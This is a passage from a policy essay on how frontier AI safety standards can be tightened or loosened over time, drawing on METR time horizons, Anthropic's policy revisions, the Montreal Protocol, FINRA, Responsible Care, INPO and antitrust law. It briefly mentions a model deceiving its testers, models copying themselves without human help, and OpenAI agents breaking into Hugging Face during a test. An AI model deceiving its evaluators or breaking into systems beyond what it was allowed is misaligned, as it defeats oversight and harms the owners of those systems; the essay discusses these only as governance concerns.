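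The last row of the table is little more than arithmetic, because it isn't clear what a 14-year horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while a project that takes people several years usually involves working with others. Tenfold increases in the horizon also aren't all equally hard. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

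The measure also overstates AI's ability on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on AI use inside two companies. At 80 per cent success, the estimates are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the METR-based estimates implied. A regulator should probably treat a doubling time of 3.6 months as the fast end of the range. On METR's earlier long-run trend, the horizon doubled every six to seven months, which would still mean roughly 3-fold to 4-fold growth in a year.

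A model's time horizon can help a regulator judge roughly how soon to look again, but it doesn't measure danger. A model could double its horizon by getting better at fixing software and be no more use to someone making a pathogen. Its horizon would also be the same whether its developer sold it only to vetted hospitals or published the weights. The regulator therefore still needs separate tests for each danger.

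### Five ways to revise a standard

| | What triggers a change | Who decides | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scheduled review** | A date | Regulator or member governments | The review is late or changes nothing |
| **Capability trigger** | A test result | Whoever runs and interprets the test | The test misses the ability or comes too late |
| **Dated tightening** | A date and limit fixed in advance | Governments, once, at the start | The limit proves unrealistic and governments postpone it |
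| **State-of-the-art duty** | A better method | The developer first, then the regulator | Nobody agrees on the best method, or the best is not good enough |
| **Expiry unless renewed** | A deadline | Whoever can grant the renewal | A useful rule lapses, or renewal becomes automatic |

Review schedules can slip, as Anthropic's did. Its first policy required testing at least every three months. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that teams would not rush. This was reasonable, because a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability. But at the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows 3.2-fold in six months, compared with 1.8-fold in three.

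A standard that tightens when models reach a set capability doesn't need a fixed schedule, but it does need a test that can still measure that capability. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If a standard had required new safeguards at 20 hours, the regulator could not have reliably told which models had reached that threshold. Even with good tasks, an evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks.

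One remedy is to set the trigger well below the dangerous level. If an ability grows tenfold between annual reviews, the trigger has to be at a tenth of the dangerous level. Anthropic once aimed for a sixfold margin, measured in computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a specific margin.

If a standard sets the dates on which its limits will tighten, nobody has to win a new vote each time. For example, it could allow testers to get past a model's safeguards in at most 5 per cent of attempts in 2027, 2 per cent in 2028 and 1 per cent in 2029. Developers would know the requirements years ahead. But if none of them could reach 1 per cent by 2029, they would all ask for a delay, and few governments would shut down a whole industry. Dates work better when the task is mostly within the developer's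 control. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of matching, by January 2027, the combined ability of outside participants in its bug bounty programme to find ways round its biological and chemical safeguards. The company met the goal in October 2026, although it chose both the goal and how to judge success.

### The duty to keep up in the EU's Code

A standard can require developers to follow the state of the art instead of setting a number that governments must keep revising. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep their safety frameworks "at least state-of-the-art". It defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A company therefore can't defend an old method just by showing that its rivals still use it.

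Each signatory must assess its framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that it is not following the framework. Those grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving its own or a similar model, a material change in how it develops models, and safeguards that have become less effective. The signatory must then update the framework without undue delay, record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. It must also update separate reports on its most capable models at least every six months, though there are exceptions, such as when a more capable replacement is about to come out.

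The Code combines three of the mechanisms: a scheduled review, triggers between reviews, and a duty whose content changes as methods improve. The Code's own text changes more slowly. The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate revisions, particularly as new technical standards appear.

The duty is hard to enforce when companies keep their best methods secret. A regulator may not know that one company has a better safeguard than its rivals, and that company may not want to share it. The EU handles a similar problem in heavy industry by publishing conclusions on the best available techniques for limiting pollution. National authorities then have four years to update factories' permits to match. An AI regulator could publish such conclusions every few months, but it would need access to several companies' safeguards to write them.

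A more serious weakness of requiring state-of-the-art methods is that the best existing method may not be good enough. If no developer can reliably stop a new model from deceiving its testers, every developer can meet the requirement and still release a model that deceives its testers. The requirement therefore needs to be combined with a limit on risk, and the Code does require each signatory to judge whether its risks are acceptable.

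Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a milder version of the duty. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at comparable cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

### What should expire

The effect of an expiry date depends on whether the rule or the permission expires. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. It did not renew the ban in 2004, so the weapons became legal again under federal law without a vote to legalize them. If a safety requirement has an expiry date, reluctant governments can end it by doing nothing.

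If a licence expires, delay hurts the developer instead. For example, if permission to sell a model lasts 12 months and the developer must pass the latest tests to renew it, the developer has a strong reason to get the tests finished on time. This is the strict default that an earlier section recommended, applied to one model at a time.

Renewals could still become a formality, because a regulator will hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses use. Expiry also does little to restrict open-weight models, since people who already have copies can keep using them.

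### How the Montreal Protocol tightened itself

The best-known working example of standards that tighten over time is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The first version of the treaty was modest, requiring developed countries to cut the five main CFCs by half by 1998 and allowing developing countries ten more years.

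The Montreal Protocol required members to reassess its controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its economics. The technology panel was especially useful because it included engineers from companies that used CFCs, such as electronics firms. They knew which replacements worked, and many wanted to stop depending on a chemical that governments might ban. In 1989 the experts reported that it was technically feasible to eliminate nearly all use of the five CFCs the treaty controlled by 2000.

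Members tightened the cuts at their next two major meetings.

| Meeting | Cuts in the five main CFCs for developed countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| **Montreal, 1987** | 20% by 1993 and 50% by 1998, after a freeze in 1989 |
| **London, 1990** | 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997 and 100% by 2000 |
| **Copenhagen, 1992** | 75% by 1994 and 100% by 1996 |

In 1987, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to halve CFCs by 1998. Five years later, they agreed to end them by 1996. They also tightened the rules on methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests. They agreed only to freeze it in 1992, then decided in 1995 that developed countries would end most uses by 2010, and in 1997 moved that date to 2005.

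A procedure called adjustment made this speed possible. If members can't reach consensus on a tighter schedule, they can adopt one by a two-thirds vote. Originally, the countries in favour also had to account for at least half of members' consumption. Since the London changes, they have needed separate majorities of developed and developing countries instead. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies members, and it binds all of them, including those that voted against it. A government that objects would have to leave the whole ozone treaty to avoid the adjustment, whereas tacit acceptance in shipping lets it stay outside a new rule.

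Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol apply only to substances that the treaty already covers. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could work the same way. Governments would ratify the list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, and could then tighten the thresholds for each one by a two-thirds vote.

In practice, members have adopted adjustments by consensus. The power to outvote a dissenter probably still helped, because a country that could not block a change had more reason to negotiate.

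### Which of these conditions AI lacks

The few companies that made most of the world's CFCs, including DuPont, which alone made about a quarter, could also sell the replacements. Once DuPont had invested in new chemicals, it had reason to want a firm ban that would stop rivals from undercutting it with CFCs. Some users also saved money by switching. The telecommunications company Nortel spent about $1 million on new equipment so that it could stop cleaning circuit boards with a CFC solvent, and saved about $4 million on the solvent and its disposal.

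Frontier AI also has few leading producers, so a treaty would initially have to cover only a handful of companies. But AI has no equivalent of the replacement chemical. A restaurant doesn't care which gas cools its refrigerator, but a customer who wants a model that can find software flaws will notice if the safe version can't. Better safeguards on a capable model are the closest thing to a substitute, and developers don't yet know how to make them reliable.

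Members of the Montreal Protocol could also restrict trade with countries outside the treaty, which would lose access to CFCs and then to products containing them. A fund paid poorer countries' extra costs. Similar tools exist for AI chips, but the United States and China would have to agree to use them for safety and not against each other.

Emissions of banned CFCs were also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. Air sampling did not require a factory's permission, whereas an outside evaluator usually needs the developer's help to test a model.

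A cap on the computing power used in training becomes less effective every year, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation. AI negotiators would have to keep tightening the cap just to keep its effect the same. The ozone negotiators didn't have this problem, because a tonne of a given CFC did as much damage in 1996 as in 1987.

### Ratchets that slipped

Even the ozone treaty had a weak point, because it allowed exemptions for critical uses of methyl bromide where farmers had no practical alternative. The United States obtained enough of them for 2005, the first year of the ban, to keep producing and importing about 30 per cent of its 1991 baseline, the same limit as in 2004. The exemptions shrank over the next decade, so the ban eventually took hold, but its timing depended on farmers rather than on the treaty's deadline.

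California had less success with electric cars. In 1990 it required large carmakers to make 2 per cent of the new cars they offered in the state emission-free in 1998, rising to 10 per cent in 2003. Batteries did not improve as quickly as regulators had hoped, and in 1996 the state dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. It later let carmakers meet much of the remaining target with cleaner petrol cars and hybrids. Any AI standard that requires a safeguard nobody has yet invented may also have to be delayed or weakened if the technology is not ready in time.

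Anthropic's policy is the closest AI example because the company has published each revision. It changed the policy five times in the first seven months of 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| **3.0** | 24 February | Ended the unconditional promise to pause, dropped the cyber category, and added regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| **3.1** | 2 April | Clarified that the AI research threshold means faster progress in AI, not more productive researchers |
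| **3.2** | 29 April | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| **3.3** | 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| **3.4** | 8 July | Narrowed the AI research threshold, reduced the number of staff who must see unredacted reports, and required the company to disclose redactions |

Version 3.4 still appears to be the latest. In mid-November, Zinner found nothing on the company's policy page newer than its August risk report.

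Anthropic gave two main reasons for the February rewrite. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers could set the pace, and it had found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid. Neither reason explains why cyberattacks were dropped from the policy. The change log describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and does not mention cyberattacks. Anthropic says in general terms that it wants to keep the policy to "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and deals with other risks elsewhere. The policy therefore required no response when Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulated cyberattack that April.

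The July change to the AI research threshold is easier to defend. If a data shortage would have halved the rate of progress and AI tools brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the rate without making progress accelerate. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wanted the threshold to catch the start of recursive self-improvement. The narrower wording did not spare Anthropic any obligations, since it declared in November that it had met the threshold anyway. That weakens the suspicion that it narrowed the threshold because it was getting close to it.

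GovAI valued Anthropic's new risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own account. It worried that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about the company's constraints to promises that Anthropic would not keep. This is a good defence of a voluntary policy, but it is also a good argument for a licence, because companies shouldn't be able to rewrite promises that they would abandon under competitive pressure.

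Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The same procedure applies whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, so the policy has never been a strict one-way ratchet. The closest provision applies only to the public safety goals, which Anthropic will "strive to avoid" weakening simply because it failed to reach them.

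Anthropic's actions can also be stricter than its promises. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But nothing outside the company would stop it from ending the pause early.

### When a useless test survives

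A ratchet can also preserve requirements that never worked or no longer work. In 1975 California began to require the foam inside furniture to resist a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers complied by adding flame-retardant chemicals, and many sold the same furniture across the country. But in a real fire the fabric usually catches first, and by the time the flame reaches the foam, it is too large for treated foam to resist. Researchers also linked some of the chemicals to health problems. California replaced the test only in 2013, over the objections of companies that made flame retardants.

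AI tests can become useless quickly, for example when every leading model scores close to the maximum. Suppose a standard starts with ten tests and adds four a year without removing any. After five years licensees must run thirty, and perhaps half of them no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Those outdated tests take up evaluators' time, and passing them easily can make a model look safer than it is.

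Some loosening of standards is sensible. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 the company concluded that this level did not justify those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further tests instead. Anthropic may have been right, but it was judging the need for safeguards it would have had to pay for.

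### A rule for loosening

Governments have reason to demand more evidence to loosen a rule than to tighten it, because wrongly loosening a rule can do far more harm than wrongly keeping it. Suppose a requirement costs licensees $10 million a year, and going without it would cause $1 billion of harm a year if it turned out to be needed. The requirement is worth having if the chance that it is needed is above 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of $1 billion is $10 million. Governments should therefore adopt it on fairly weak evidence, and remove it only when they are at least 99 per cent sure that they don't need it. If the possible harm were only $20 million, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and there would be no reason to demand more evidence for loosening than for tightening. Demanding much more evidence for loosening makes sense for rules on pathogens and loss of control, but not for rules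 on the format of a safety report.

A licensing treaty could have separate rules for changing the level of protection and for changing the test that measures it. Replacing a test should be fairly easy. Evaluators would run the old and new tests side by side on the same models, and members could drop the old test if the new one caught every dangerous model that the old one did. Lowering the level of protection should be much harder.

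| | To tighten | To loosen |
|---|---|---|
| **Who makes the case** | Any member or the treaty's technical staff | The government or licensee that wants the change |
| **Evidence** | One complete attack by a model, or one serious incident | 72 failed attempts in a row, in tests by each of two independent teams |
| **Vote** | Two-thirds of members | Two-thirds, including a majority of states with no frontier developer |
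| **Start** | Immediately, subject to a later confirming vote | After six months' notice, with the old rule returning automatically after a serious incident |

Suppose hospitals improve their defences, and a developer asks to remove safeguards from a model that could once break into them. Evaluators update the simulated network, and two teams each have the model attack it 72 times. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail every attempt only about 0.06 per cent of the time. But a model with a 1 per cent success rate would fail every attempt about 24 per cent of the time, and criminals who tried it a thousand times would succeed about ten times. For the most serious dangers, governments would have to require far more than 72 attempts per team.

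The treaty should also rule out some grounds for loosening standards. Neither a licensee's failure to meet a requirement nor a rival's weaker safeguard is evidence that the requirement is unnecessary, though either may justify extra time or help.

The main objection is that governments may refuse to tighten a standard if they expect never to be able to loosen it again. The danger is greatest when the evidence for a new test is thin. A new requirement could therefore start with a one-year trial, after which members would have to confirm it by the same two-thirds vote. The higher bar for loosening would apply only after that vote, so a government unsure about a test could vote to try it without committing to it permanently.

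## Standards bodies run by the developers

Governments can take years to tighten a rule, and some industries have tried to move faster by regulating themselves. A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or funds to write and enforce rules for its members. Member companies pay fees, and their staff usually sit on the committees that write the rules. Inspectors or auditors check that members follow the rules, and the organisation can fine, suspend or expel those that break them. In some industries a government agency also approves the rules and can overturn the penalties.

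Penalties work much better when leaving the standards body would cost a company more than paying them. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping a safeguard, and the body catches half of all violations. A fine of more than $100 million would make skipping it unprofitable on average. But if membership is voluntary and worth only $30 million to the developer, it will resign rather than pay a larger fine. Its expected loss is then at most $15 million, so it will skip the safeguard. If the law shuts down any company that leaves, membership is worth as much as the whole business, and the body can collect the full fine.

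### How FINRA gets its power

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees about 3,200 US brokerage firms and more than 600,000 of their workers. It sets exams for brokers, writes rules on how they treat customers and sends examiners to check firms' records. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, mostly for misleading customers and for failures that locked them out of their accounts. Robinhood could not have escaped by resigning, because US law bars nearly all brokers from dealing with the public unless they belong to FINRA.

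The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must send its rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, hear appeals from members that FINRA has punished, and remove FINRA's officers if they fail to enforce the rules. Governors from outside the industry outnumber those from within it on FINRA's board.

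This supervision has mattered. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and the dealers' profits high. FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, was responsible for policing the dealers but had not stopped them. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD and made it spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

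American courts may also require public supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought the Constitution probably barred a private body from putting a company out of business on its own authority. If Congress required AI developers to join a private standards body, that body would probably need a public supervisor too.

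### The plan for a Standards Authority

In July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led body, modeled on FINRA, that would vet frontier AI models before release and slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Less than a week later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input.

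The White House drafted an executive order. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. The draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to a Chinese account of the talks (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

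The three companies are now planning a body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had apparently not launched it by early December.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Authority would write rules on pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. It would also work out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. The companies have not decided whether it would test models itself. Some of the planners think CAISI, the government's testing body, has too few resources for the job, but they have not decided how to divide the work.

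| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Undecided, with no law to compel anyone |
| **Board** | More outsiders than industry members | Undecided |
| **Rules** | SEC can reject or rewrite them | No government approval |
| **Inspection** | FINRA's own examiners | Certified outside auditors, perhaps with its own tests |
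| **Penalties** | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Not set out |
| **Appeals** | To the SEC, then the courts | Not set out |
| **Money** | Members' fees and other charges | Probably the industry |

The Standards Authority would therefore resemble FINRA in form but lack the two features that give FINRA most of its power. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models. Its departure would also do much more damage than a broker's departure from FINRA, where losing one ordinary member's fees would make little difference. If the three founders split the Standards Authority's cost equally, a resignation would remove a third of its budget and one of the companies it most needed to bind.

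Testing frontier models is expensive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis as writing that funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to pay for technical staff and computing power. If the law required developers to pay a levy whether or not they liked the body's decisions, the body could use the industry's money with less risk of losing it.

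Candidates for the leading posts reportedly include Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, is on the list of possible scientific advisers. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. Well-known outsiders would make the body more credible, but they would need the power to publish unwelcome findings and protection from dismissal by the founders. Barnes would bring rare expertise in testing, though METR might want the same body to certify it as an auditor.

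### Who would be left out

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting the largest companies write them. Cohere has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with those companies, but the concern is reasonable. If the founders certified only auditors who used the founders' testing software, every other developer would have to adapt to it.

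The planners don't expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. The Standards Authority would decide which models are capable enough to need assessment, and those companies could later come under standards they had no part in writing. A simple remedy would be to give smaller developers and outside experts seats on the drafting committees from the start.

A public supervisor would not necessarily solve these problems. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls, because a president could use such a regulator to help friendly companies or punish critics. That is a good reason to make the supervisor independent, as Majone recommended for regulators generally, but an industry body with no supervisor could still go easy on its founders.

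International membership is harder still. A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to accept fines that an American agency had approved, and Beijing might not allow it to. Chinese companies could join a purely private body more easily, but such a body could not stop them from leaving. National regulators could make membership a condition of each licence and supervise the body jointly. They would then have to agree on the supervisor's powers, and would face the same voting and veto problems that governments face in writing the standard itself.

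### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after news of the Standards Authority broke, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

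1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
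4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

Banks use a similar arrangement, and it has some value. An engineer under pressure to finish a model may ignore a warning, but will find it harder to hide one from an internal team, an auditor and a board committee. But each company still chooses its own controls and how strict they are. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Two companies could both pass their audits even if one tested its model for a week and the other for three months.

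The accord contains no penalties for companies that ignore it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". Others could still enforce parts of it indirectly:

- California could act if a developer copied the commitments into the safety framework that SB 53 requires and then broke them, but the maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation.
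- The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, which may include making a public safety promise and not keeping it.
- Shareholders could sue a listed company such as Anthropic if it misled them about its audits and the share price fell when the truth came out.
- The White House can put pressure on companies, and its SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

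All of these are weaker than a licence condition, and most depend on someone finding out that a company has broken a promise. The four layers produce reports for the board, not the public.

Supporters and critics disagree mainly about whether the accord is a first step or the last one. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation.

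The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Meta and Nvidia could thus join work like the Standards Authority's, although their chief executives had opposed the earlier plan. Including them would widen the membership, but it might also give reluctant companies more influence over what the others require.

The developers already have one joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and members agreed in 2025 to share safety information. The forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 on a framework for jailbreaks. It publishes guidance and funds research but doesn't license, inspect or fine its members.

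### Chemical plants that improved more slowly

The chemical industry has tried self-regulation without penalties. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in December 1984, chemical companies feared tough new laws, and in 1988 the main American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other subjects. They assessed their own progress, and outside audits were not compulsory in the early years.

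In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. They used US federal data on toxic emissions from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, adjusted for how dangerous each chemical was and for the size and type of each plant. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggested that poor performers could join to improve their reputation and then do little, because nobody would expel them.

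Companies chose whether to join, so the slower progress might partly reflect the kinds of companies that joined. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and still found that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they estimated that membership cut industrial accidents by more than two-thirds. One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks a company's own factory, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people.

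A developers' standards body might show the same pattern. It could do well at preventing the theft of model weights, which hurts the company that loses them, and badly at limiting the help that models give criminals, which mostly hurts outsiders.

### Nuclear operators that watched each other

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Every company that operated a commercial reactor joined. INPO sends teams, including experienced staff from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants, and chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

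Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island and every company joined INPO, leaving no non-members to compare. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor government inspectors had noticed.

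The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the government regulator worked together. INPO had criticized the plant's managers for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the two most senior executives left within about a year. Joseph Rees, who tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that INPO's influence depended heavily on the commission's power to close plants.

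| | Responsible Care, early years | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Who joined** | Only some chemical companies | Every nuclear operator |
| **Who checked** | Members themselves | Inspectors and staff from other companies |
| **Cost of poor performance** | Very little | Pressure from other chief executives, and higher insurance premiums |
| **Government backing** | Pollution laws, with no direct link to the programme | A regulator that could close plants |

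Nuclear companies also had an unusual reason to help each other, because another meltdown anywhere in the country might have led the public to demand the closure of every plant. Most of the companies sold electricity in separate regions, so one could teach another how to avoid accidents without losing customers to it.

AI developers share the first reason to some extent. After OpenAI's agents broke into the code-hosting site Hugging Face during a test, the public became alarmed about the whole industry. But developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a rival's accident can bring them business, so they will be much more reluctant to let each other's engineers inspect their laboratories. An AI standards body could use independent inspectors instead, and if the law required developers to carry insurance, insurers could charge those with poor grades more. The body would still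 need a regulator with the power to stop a model's release.

### When rivals may write rules together

Competing companies that agree on standards can break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. American courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint standard against its harm to competition, but they generally treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the reason.

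A shared test of whether AI models help users make biological weapons would probably be lawful under US antitrust law if any developer could use it and the companies did not share their prices or release plans with each other. An agreement not to release new models before June is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. Good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

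Companies can also misuse a standards body to keep out a rival's product. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to vote down a proposal to approve plastic pipes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel company behind the plan could be liable under antitrust law. If a developers' body voted to exclude open-weight models without good technical evidence, the makers of those models could bring a similar case.

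Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. The subscribers will need to show an actual agreement, because American courts don't treat similar statements or behaviour as enough. But a standards body gives rivals regular occasions to meet, and its emails and minutes could become evidence in later cases.

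Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said the work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports. It would be much less useful for an agreed slowdown, because customers could still sue even if the Justice Department promised not to.

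Only Congress could give companies firm protection from antitrust suits in American courts. A 2004 law partly protects standards organisations, but not the companies that take part in them. An organisation that registers with the government and follows open, balanced procedures pays only actual damages if it loses an antitrust case, instead of three times that amount. Public supervision can protect an industry further. In 1975 the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix brokers' commissions because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. The founders of the Standards Authority gave up the best argument for similar treatment when they went ahead without a supervisor.

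A common standard would also have to satisfy competition authorities outside the United States. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on diesel emissions technology. The carmakers were allowed to cooperate on the technology, but they had used their meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. AI developers can reduce this risk by agreeing only on minimum requirements and leaving every company free to exceed them.

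## How developers weaken standards and what limits them

Developers can weaken a standard without breaking antitrust law by influencing the public authority that writes it. Regulatory capture means steering a rule or regulator towards the interests of the firms it governs. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit.

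Stigler's main example was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the country, limits were stricter where railways carried goods over short distances, because trucks threatened them most there. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were better, so the railways did not get everything they wanted.

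Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think researchers accept this kind of evidence too easily. Nearly every regulation helps somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They ask an accuser to show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated precisely enough that a critic could prove it wrong.
2. That the rule moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
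3. That the industry intended this, acted on it, and plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests using the laws a legislature has passed as one measure of the public interest. This makes the test much easier to apply, though it misses any weakening before the law passed.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the rule than without it, from strong capture, where it would be better to scrap or replace the rule. They suspect weak capture is common. The sensible response to weak capture is to repair the rule.

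### When incumbents want strict rules

Capture can also make a rule stricter. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep out new competitors, and noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new trunk airlines since 1938. Safety rules can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe far better than small ones.

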